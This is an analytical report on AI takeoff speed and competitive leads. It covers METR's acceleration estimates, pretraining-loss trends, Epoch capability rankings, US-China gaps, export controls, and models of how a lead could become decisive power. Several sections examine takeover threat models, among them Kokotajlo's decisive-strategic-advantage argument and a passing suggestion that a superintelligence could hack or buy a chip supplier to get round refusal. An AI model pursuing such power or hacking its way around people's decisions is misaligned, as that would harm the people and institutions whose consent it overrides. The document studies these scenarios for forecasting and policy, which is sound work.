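METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the change in late 2025, and its estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from every developer. METR bases its confidence that AI is now the main cause on the redacted evidence. If nostalgebraist is right, the doubling was a one-time jump and is weak evidence about whether progress will keep accelerating. New models should help to settle this, because a feedback loop would speed up Anthropic's progress again without another change in training methods to explain it.

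### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

A second set of data comes from OpenAI, which published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

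The steep fall looks like the start of an intelligence explosion, but it could also be one company catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power that was already available. If so, the fall should end once OpenAI has used up this backlog.

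Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Two indexes of overall capability also show no similar break, according to a METR research note of 5 December reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use longer outputs. The break is weak evidence for a short takeoff until it shows up in what models can do.

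### The case for a longer takeoff

People and organisations need time to change how they work, so AI's effects could spread slowly even if its abilities improved quickly. This argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and factories, and weaker for an AI company, which can give its own agents more work without waiting for customers or regulators. So an AI could far surpass human experts inside a laboratory while the economy outside had hardly changed. The open-ended nature of some AI research matters more for the length of takeoff, because nobody can check whether a line of research is worth a year of work as quickly as a computer can check whether new code runs faster.

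Patel nevertheless expects rapid progress, partly because AI has done so well on tasks that are easy to check. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argues that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Automated research would then produce so much progress in one year that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, perhaps by 2027. Earlier in 2026, he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away.

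The speed of takeoff then depends largely on research taste. In mid-2026 Halstead mentioned preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched the taste of human experts, but only on tasks whose results can be checked. If taste improves more slowly on open-ended problems, people will still choose the experiments, and takeoff could last for years even with excellent coding agents.

Experts already disagreed about takeoff speed before the recent acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop, describes some observers who saw a path to fully automated research and rapid acceleration, and others who saw only an extension of existing software tools. METR's findings make the second view harder to hold, though AI could still speed up research greatly without replacing the people who direct it. METR found that AI could not yet make highly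 significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

### Forecasts of its length

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, describes a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence within about a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, the same takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, the figure was closer to 75%. A constant pace is only a rough guide, since developers' computing power and staff may grow more slowly, while AI's help with research may grow faster.

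The group's forecasts changed a lot during 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because agents were succeeding at longer programming tasks.

METR's report then changed their minds about a later milestone, a superhuman AI researcher. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. If METR was right, AI was already speeding up progress as much as it does five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario.

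This forecast relies on METR's estimate, so it does not independently confirm a fast takeoff. Christiano's forecast of the same month also relies partly on that estimate. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and still need several years to reach superintelligence, if r were below 1 or experiments became the main limit. The evidence for an early start is therefore better than the evidence for a short takeoff. What developers have published so far is consistent with a takeoff of a year or two, counted from automated coding, and with a much shorter one in which the last improvements arrive within months of each other.

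## How does acceleration turn a lead of months into a large gap?

If two developers follow the same path and one is a few months behind, the capability gap between them is the progress the leader made in those months. For effective compute, the gap depends on how long a doubling takes:

leader's effective compute ÷ rival's = 2^(calendar lead ÷ doubling time)

With a three-month lead and a doubling time of six months, the leader is half a doubling ahead and has about 1.4 times its rival's effective compute. With a doubling time of one month, the leader is three doublings ahead and has 8 times as much. In both cases the rival needs three months to reach the leader's present level. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts past growth in effective compute at roughly tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. At that rate, a developer with a three-month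 lead has about 1.8 times its rival's effective compute.

This ratio widens only while doublings are getting shorter, so fast growth alone does not widen it. If a new technique helps two developers equally, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to national economies, using an equation in which growth speeds up as output rises. Under that equation, a country that starts with twice its rival's output has three times its rival's output once its own has doubled, and 11 times once its own has grown tenfold.

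A lead of a few months produces the largest gap near the end of a takeoff. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month takeoff from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. After about 15 months, progress is only halfway between those two points. The table applies Gan's equations to a leader and a rival that follows the same path three months later.

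| Months since the leader automated coding | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 0% | 4 points |
| 9 | 18% | 10% | 8 points |
| 15 | 49% | 29% | 20 points |
| 18 | 100% | 49% | 51 points |

When the leader finishes, the rival is only about halfway. With steady progress, the rival would be five-sixths of the way. The 18 months and the steepness of the curve are both assumptions. In the model, AI at the end of takeoff makes research ten times as productive as AI at the start does, for the same amount of compute.

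The rival still finishes three months later, unless the leader has used the time to stop it. A short takeoff can give the leader a huge advantage, but if the leader's AI then stops improving, the advantage lasts only as long as the calendar lead.

Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which would greatly widen the gap between OpenAI and a rival three months behind on the same path. But acceleration by one developer widens the gap only if that developer was already ahead, and if gw is right about the backlog, the steep fall may partly have brought OpenAI level with its competitors.

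### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He assumed that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a description he had heard from Christiano. On that assumption, he put the chance of such an advantage at 30% or more.

Kokotajlo began with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. He borrowed the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. On that scale, he guessed, Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. No state did conquer the world, he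 thought, because none was 30 years ahead of its contemporaries.

If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress would take from three years down to about four months. A project with a lead of that length might then be as dominant as Germany would have been in 1910 with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's.

Kokotajlo argued that one project could get so far ahead by hoarding its innovations, even if the rest of the world does much more research. Every project can use published ideas as well as its own secret ones, so the leader needs more secret ideas than any single rival but doesn't have to invent more than everyone else combined. Having more ideas also speeds up the leader's research, which helps it find new ones.

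The project would have to keep its secrets for years. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because people and institutions would still work at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but he thought a company could keep secrets better than a whole economy. The project would also need money while it kept its best inventions off the market. DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it.

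In Kokotajlo's illustration, the leading companies stop publishing early in the takeoff. The front-runner begins a year ahead, but leaks and sales reduce its lead to six months. He wrote that six months would by then be equivalent to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At the speeds he assumed elsewhere, it would be equivalent to 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below the 30 years his argument needs.

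### What his readers objected to

One reader doubted that Germany could have won in 1910, because its army depended on supplies that the world of 1910 could not provide. Its tanks would have won battles until they ran out of fuel, and captured factories could not have made enough fuel or good enough steel. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have taken western Europe first and converted its industry, but then conceded that he might be wrong. The reader also mentioned Afghanistan, which the United States invaded with roughly the technological lead Kokotajlo had in mind, but where it was defeated politically. A technological lead gives power only to those who can supply and use the technology, and even then it may not achieve their goal.

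Another reader pointed out that the figure of 30 years came from contests involving large states. An AI project that spent a billion dollars a year was about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, and would have to double about 17 times to match the rest of the world economy. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with an even smaller share of the region's income and ruled the region three years later. But Cortés's success also depended heavily on context, since he had many thousands of local allies.

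Hoarding inventions also looked expensive, because companies that sold theirs could soon outspend one that kept its own secret. Kokotajlo largely accepted this, and suggested that a government could tax the booming economy to pay for a secret project. A company could also sell access to its AI without revealing how it works, much as Google sells search advertising without publishing its search algorithm.

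### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo says none of these readers found his real mistake. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* first restates the argument more carefully. A lead of four months to three years at the start of a gradual takeoff would probably be decisive if the leader kept it for a few years. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. The leader would have a reasonable chance of keeping one because secrecy protects its ideas, success attracts talent and investment, and large companies can lobby for rules that hold back competitors.

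The last step of Kokotajlo's argument is mistaken. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the rival is a year behind. If progress everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 100 secrets keep it only about five weeks behind. To stay a year ahead, the leader now needs 1,000 secrets. Kokotajlo had shown that the number of secrets would probably grow, but not that it would grow fast enough to keep the leader the same number of months ahead.

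If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the lead in time stays constant, as it does for the two identical cars in Kokotajlo's comparison. In a more realistic case, the leader produces 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public sources. Kokotajlo compares this to a strong wind that pushes both cars. The distance between them grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a lot. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

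Kokotajlo still believed that such a lead would be decisive if it lasted, and that leads of this length were common. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. A reader suggested that the original conclusion had survived. Kokotajlo agreed that a decisive advantage remained possible, but said the corrected argument led to nearly the opposite conclusion. It is harder for any project to stay far ahead when research is spread more widely among projects.

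He still thought a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely than in past periods of rapid progress, because spying and leaking would not speed up as much as AI research. He also admitted some confusion, since his model seemed to conflict with the many sudden takeovers in history.

Another reader asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas after all. Kokotajlo thought it might, and that a model built on this would be better than his own. In the example above, the leader has 100 secrets both before and after the acceleration, so its lead in ideas stays the same even though its lead in time shrinks. Even then, the leader would need more secrets to become more dominant.

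### Does copying speed up too?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a belief that once AI does the research, any gap between developers can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. That follows if progress keeps accelerating and developers learn nothing from one another. If they do learn from one another, the result depends on how quickly they copy each other's advances.

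Suppose a follower relies on copying and reproduces each of the leader's advances after six months. If effective compute doubles every six months, the leader has twice as much as the follower. If research then becomes ten times as fast, a doubling takes 18 days.

| Copying becomes | Follower's delay | Leader's effective compute, relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| no faster | 6 months | about 1,000 times |
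| 3 times as fast | 2 months | about 10 times |
| 10 times as fast | 18 days | 2 times |

A six-month lead becomes a thousandfold gap if research speeds up but copying stays at its old pace. If copying speeds up as much as research, the lead shrinks to 18 days and the gap doesn't change.

In a 2025 comment on Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo said he thought that even if China were progressing at 100 times the normal speed, engineers elsewhere would still need about as long as they do now to reverse-engineer a Chinese product. Davidson replied that copying should speed up at least as much as invention, because the copier starts with clues, such as the product itself.

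Davidson and Kokotajlo were imagining different followers. Davidson assumed that both sides had similarly capable AI, whereas Kokotajlo was thinking of people trying to copy a superintelligence. Kokotajlo agreed that countries with their own superintelligent workforce might copy almost 100 times as fast. But he noted that in *AI 2027*, when the leader's AI has made algorithmic progress 100 times as fast, a project six months behind does not yet have AI that matches the best human researchers. Davidson then accepted that reverse engineering with this weaker AI could plausibly be too slow.

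A follower's ability to copy the leader depends partly on how far behind it is. A follower that is only slightly behind has good AI to copy with and can stay close, while one that is far behind copies at nearer human speed and falls further back. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports a similar split in a model of two rival economies, where leads either fade or compound.

Some kinds of copying let a competitor skip most of the leader's work. *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes* gives the example of a company that uses each of its models to train the next. If it releases the latest one, a competitor can use that model to train its successor without building the earlier ones. The leader could respond by keeping its best models for internal use, but the competitor might still steal one. Kokotajlo expects theft to become harder once AI systems replace the people who know the secrets,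 since there will be nobody to bribe or recruit. Davidson agrees, but thinks most technology spreads through sales and publication anyway. OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, made similar systems much easier to build, even though it did not include the method.

The recent break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that secrets are not yet safe enough for Kokotajlo's 2019 argument to hold. A leader that was still ahead later in the takeoff could protect its lead better then.

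### From effective compute to power

A gap in effective compute is easier to understand when converted into months of past progress. At tenfold growth a year, an eightfold gap is about 11 months of progress, so the leading company's AI would be as far ahead of its rival's as a new model used to be ahead of one released 11 months earlier. That is a large commercial advantage, but a gap of that size has never given a developer power over a state.

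Davidson estimated that in an explosion like the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead would become a gap of about a million times, equal to six years of progress at the past rate. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses Greenblatt's estimate to describe what such a gain might bring. A developer with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person, might end up with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Each would also surpass the best human expert by about three times the distance between that expert and a median one. Nobody has built AI that capable, so this last comparison is little more than a guess.

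Even existing models can be similar on one measure and differ considerably on another. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3.

The step from ability to power is weaker still. Kokotajlo argued in 2025 that a six-month lead at 100 times normal speed would be like a 50-year lead in military technology. That assumes the leader can not only design weapons 100 times as fast, but also test and manufacture them at that speed. Like Germany in 1910, the leader would depend on what the rest of the world could supply. Davidson's example was ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. ASML could refuse a bad offer from the leader, wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought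 a superintelligence would get round this by hacking ASML, buying it or paying its suppliers to switch. Davidson still expected a delay of many months, which could use up most of the lead.

The leader's supply of chips also matters, because a lead stays the same length in time only if both developers can accelerate equally fast. Kokotajlo imagined that Israel had 5% of the world's compute and a six-month lead in an intelligence explosion, while the United States had more than ten times as much compute. He dropped the example almost at once because he thought the United States would catch up quickly.

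A leader that has to win through economic growth may need much longer than six months. In Sytsma's simulations, a lead took a median of about ten years to become extreme economic dominance through an intelligence explosion, though sometimes only three, according to a summary also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*. A leader a few months ahead would have to keep its rivals from catching up for most of that time, or find a faster route to power.

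## How far ahead are the leading developers, and do leads last?

Developers rarely reveal how good their best AI is, so outsiders estimate leads from the models that companies release. A single test can't separate models that get nearly everything right, so Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates how results on each test improve with a model's overall ability, which lets it put a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale.

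GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score rose by about 11 points between then and April 2026, or 1.3 points a month, so one point corresponds to roughly three weeks of progress.

The table shows the best model from each of nine developers in Epoch AI's data from mid-2026. The last column shows how much later each model was released than the first model from any developer to score at least as high.

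| Developer | Best model | Released in 2026 | Score | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.3 | none |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 161.0 | 7 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 155.1 | 2 weeks |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 154.6 | 4 months |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.2 | 6 months |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.7 | 7 months |
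| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.4 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | 149.7 | 8 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 17 April | 148.9 | 8 months |

OpenAI and Anthropic were effectively level. Epoch's margin of error puts GPT-5.5 Pro between 158 and 170, and the order of the top two depends on the version of the data. In June, ProPakistani, a technology news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, giving Anthropic its first lead on the index since June 2024.

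How far Google appears to trail depends on when you measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out two weeks after the first models that were as good. By June, the leaders were six points ahead of it, or nearly five months of progress, because Google had not yet released anything stronger. Developers that release large improvements at different times will seem to fall behind and catch up even if their research is equally advanced.

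The top models were still changing in November. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models on its own index, placed OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released the same month, was only slightly better than the model before it.

### How long leads have lasted

GPT-4, released in March 2023, led Epoch AI's index for about a year. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

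A company can hold the lead for longer than any one of its models does. On the mid-2026 scores, Google took the lead from OpenAI on 18 November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro and lost it 23 days later to GPT-5.2. OpenAI then led until June with four successive models, though its margin over Anthropic was at one point only 0.3 points. First place therefore changed hands two or three times in about seven months, depending on whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 Pro was the better model.

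These are leads among released models, and a developer may have a much better model in-house. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected partners. Its best generally available model at the time, Claude Opus 4.7, was five points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, a gap equal to nearly four months of progress. Anthropic closed that gap in seven weeks by releasing Claude Fable 5. The public scores in April had made OpenAI's lead look much safer than it was.

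The public figures give the correct lead in time if every developer waits equally long before releasing a model. If the front-runner waits longer than its rivals, as one would expect of a company worried about misuse or copying, the figures understate its lead. They also become less useful as progress speeds up, because a three-month delay then hides a larger gap in capability. METR has studied Anthropic from the inside, but it could not publish most of its best evidence. No outsider can currently compare several companies from the inside.

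### Open-weight and Chinese models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training, and run the model on their own computers. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights secret. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated the lag at three months.

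Four months may be too low. When models are this close, the method of measurement can double the estimated lag. Epoch AI also gives the average gap as 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months to cover. Measured by release dates, as in the table, the open-weight models from Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are between five and eight months behind.

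Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the gap between closed and open models is not the same as the gap between the United States and China. Alibaba's best model is closed, for example. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Nationality is a poor guide to how far behind a particular company is. In the table, xAI, an American company, was about as far behind as China's DeepSeek.

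Other measurements suggest a much smaller gap between US and Chinese models. Stanford University's AI Index found that it had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026). In May 2023, the gap had been between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%.

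A model can score only a few percent lower than the leader and still be months behind. On Epoch's index, Alibaba's best model scored 5% less than GPT-5.5 Pro, but it came out six months after the first American model with a score at least as high as its own. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If Epoch subtracted 100 points from every score, the gap would become 13%, with no change to the ranking or the delay.

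Stanford also found that the two countries had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", which contradicts Epoch's finding that American models had always been in front. The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement. Chinese developers sometimes win on particular skills, as Z.ai did in June when GLM-5.2 topped a ranking of coding agents. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, only seven weeks after Claude Opus 4.8 came out. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But Moonshot chose which 35 results to publish, and developers tend to publish favorable ones.

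The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Stanford. It judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months older, and found that the gap was widening. The Decoder, a news site, suspects the agency of a political agenda and points out that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap. Epoch's scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 are within half a point of each other, which supports the agency's comparison of the two models, but its scores give less support to the claim that the gap is widening.

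### How followers catch up

A developer that copies the leader's methods can skip much of the leader's trial and error. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about a seventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and less than half of what GPT-4 needed in 2023. Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, and DeepSeek's engineers may have found many of the efficiency gains themselves rather than copied them.

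The oldest way to catch up is to read what the leader publishes, but leaders now publish less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose their training code, model sizes or the amount of data they use, according to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's report. Developers released 95 notable models in 2025, 80 of them without training code and only four as fully open source. When a company does release a model's weights, competitors can study the model and build on it without repeating the training.

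People who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. A thief who took the weights would have the leader's model without training anything. The recent break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic make theft more than a theoretical risk.

A rival can also learn from a model without stealing it, through distillation. The rival sends the model many questions and tasks, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It doesn't see the weights or learn how the developer trained them, but it gets examples of good answers that would otherwise be expensive to produce.

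Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts told Fortune that efficiency was also part of the explanation. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, attributes the small gap to Chinese researchers' talent, large-scale distillation and loopholes in export controls. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in this account.

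If the leader slows down, how quickly a follower catches up depends on where the follower's progress comes from. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, including through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as research tools. If the leader stopped, a follower seven months behind would catch up in about seven months if it relied on its own research. A follower that depended on American inputs could take much longer, because it would run out of things to copy.

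### What keeps a lead open

The United States' clearest advantage is computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis of manufacturers' plans which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Chinese chipmakers also lack access to the most advanced machines for printing chips and struggle to make enough fast memory. The United States also leads in private investment in AI, which was $285.9 billion, 23 times the Chinese figure.

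More chips let a developer run more experiments, which leads to better algorithms. They also let it serve more customers, who pay for the next round of chips. Anthropic therefore thinks better algorithms can't substitute for computing power, since finding them takes a lot of it. The company estimates that the United States was at least several months ahead in May 2026 and could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes.

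Computing power alone has not guaranteed a lead, though. Epoch estimates, in figures it admits are speculative, that xAI used about eight times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. The two models came out a month apart in 2025, and Grok 4 scored three points lower. If Chinese developers had as little useful computing power as Anthropic's comparison suggests, a steady gap of six or seven months would also be surprisingly small. Either they have had access to many more chips than Huawei makes, or copying and efficiency have made up much of the difference.

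A leader can also make itself harder to copy by restricting access to its models. Nobody outside the company can distil a model that it uses only internally, and a limited release, such as that of Claude Mythos Preview, reduces the number of people who could try. But restricting access also reduces the company's revenue, which leaves it less money for chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead kept selling access to most of their models while trying to detect and block customers who use them for distillation.

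### The November 2026 rule on remote chips

American export controls originally covered chips shipped to China. A Chinese company could avoid them by renting chips in another country and using them over the internet. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department tried to close this loophole with a rule that took effect on the 19th. Data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies now need licensed chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the rule and American companies' measures against distillation as a double threat to Chinese developers.

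Citing a Reuters report, Faisal (2026) writes in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* that Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In that case, its next model, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027.

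Suppose each new Moonshot model is six months behind the leader on the day it comes out. Just before the next release, the company's best model would be 12 months behind if it releases a model every six months, and 18 months behind if it releases one every 12 months. The gap between the two countries would grow by less, because other Chinese developers would release models in between. It could grow by more if the shortage of chips also made each new model weaker.

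Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and one of Reuters' sources said the rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. The rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters published this, so it can't explain much of the delay up to then. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also attributes the slowdown to the new barriers to distillation. All these figures are forecasts from unnamed people at or close to the companies. They can be tested by checking whether Chinese models released in 2027 are more than seven months behind.

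### When does a lead feed itself?

Leads in AI have mostly been short so far, but they could last longer if a leader's advantages started to reinforce one another. Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, models this for two rival economies. He calls the result a decisive economic advantage, in which the leader's advantage keeps growing and the follower's own policies can no longer restore the balance.

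The model tracks three gaps. The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI is, the deployment gap is how much more widely its economy uses AI, and the hardware gap is how much more capacity it has to run AI. In some versions, the leader also gradually builds up more factories and other ordinary capital. Better AI is worth using more widely. Wider use provides data and experience that improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

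Other forces shrink the gaps. Technology spreads to the follower, and the leader's use of AI levels off once it has reached most of the economy. While both sides have enough hardware, and after any initial head start has ended, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in technology gap = (learning from deployment × deployment gap) − (diffusion × technology gap)

change in deployment gap = (quality-driven deployment × technology gap) − (saturation × deployment gap)

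Learning from deployment is how much wider use improves the technology, and quality-driven deployment is how much better technology increases use. The lead grows if

learning from deployment × quality-driven deployment > diffusion × saturation

For illustration, if diffusion is a hypothetical 0.15 and saturation is 0.2, their product is 0.03. The lead grows if learning from deployment and quality-driven deployment are both 0.3, because their product is 0.09, which is more than 0.03. If they are instead 0.1 and 0.2, their product is 0.02 and the lead shrinks.

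The two feedbacks are multiplied because each gap grows only if the other is large enough. With both feedbacks at 0.3, the technology gap grows if the deployment gap is more than half the size of the technology gap, and the deployment gap grows if it is less than one and a half times the size of the technology gap. Between these limits, each gap keeps the other growing. With the weaker feedbacks, both gaps cannot grow at once, because the deployment gap would have to be more than one and a half times the technology gap and also smaller than it.

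| | Stronger feedback | Weaker feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from deployment | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Quality-driven deployment | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product of the two | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Diffusion × saturation | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gaps in the long run | double every 5½ years | halve every 22 years |

The gaps are logarithmic, so doubling a gap turns a twofold advantage into a fourfold one. The last row shows that a lead can shrink and still last for many years. Diffusion alone would halve the technology gap in under five years, but even weak feedback stretches this to 22 years.

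### When hardware runs short

The condition changes once the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run. Its lead then depends on how much of its extra income it invests in hardware. If investment responds quickly, the lead grows when

learning from deployment × reinvestment > diffusion × (hardware catch-up − reinvestment)

Hardware catch-up is the rate at which the follower would otherwise close the hardware gap. If learning from deployment stays at 0.3, diffusion stays at 0.15, and hardware catch-up is 0.2, the lead grows only if reinvestment is above about 0.067. On Sytsma's scale, that means spending nearly 7% of national income a year on AI infrastructure. Global spending on cloud computing in 2025 was a few tenths of a percent of world output, so the leader in this example would need to spend on a scale closer to wartime mobilisation.

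Neither condition is needed in a software intelligence explosion, because the leader's better AI improves itself faster than the follower can copy it. The technology gap then grows even if deployment contributes nothing. Sytsma caps this self-reinforcing growth at 0.5 a year, based on Eth and Davidson's work. The figure of about 0.5 assumes that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of that progress matters to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. Sytsma chose the last two values for simplicity.

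### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the real values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations using random values from wide ranges. Each simulation started with a head start of three months to two years and covered 20 years. The table shows how often the model's forces pulled the two economies back towards equality, and how often the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's. Ranges in the table cover fast and slow investment.

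| Head start | Forces favour catching up | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 62% | 58% |

In the simulations, a longer head start hardly affected whether the lead grew, but it made an extreme gap more likely within 20 years. When the lead grew without becoming extreme, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

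These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma let the technology gap's own rate of change vary evenly from −0.3 to 0.5 a year. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so well over half of the simulations contained an intelligence explosion by assumption. Those simulations produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps. Another 80 came from reinvestment in hardware. Only two came from the loop between learning and deployment, because an economy that uses much more AI soon runs short of hardware.

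The range of diffusion rates may also be too low. Even at the fastest rate in the range, halving a technology gap would take more than two years, whereas GPT-4's lead over all its competitors disappeared in about one year. The comparison is loose, since Sytsma's technology gap covers a whole economy and Epoch's scores cover only models. But if AI spreads between countries as quickly as it has spread between developers, fewer leads would grow without an intelligence explosion.

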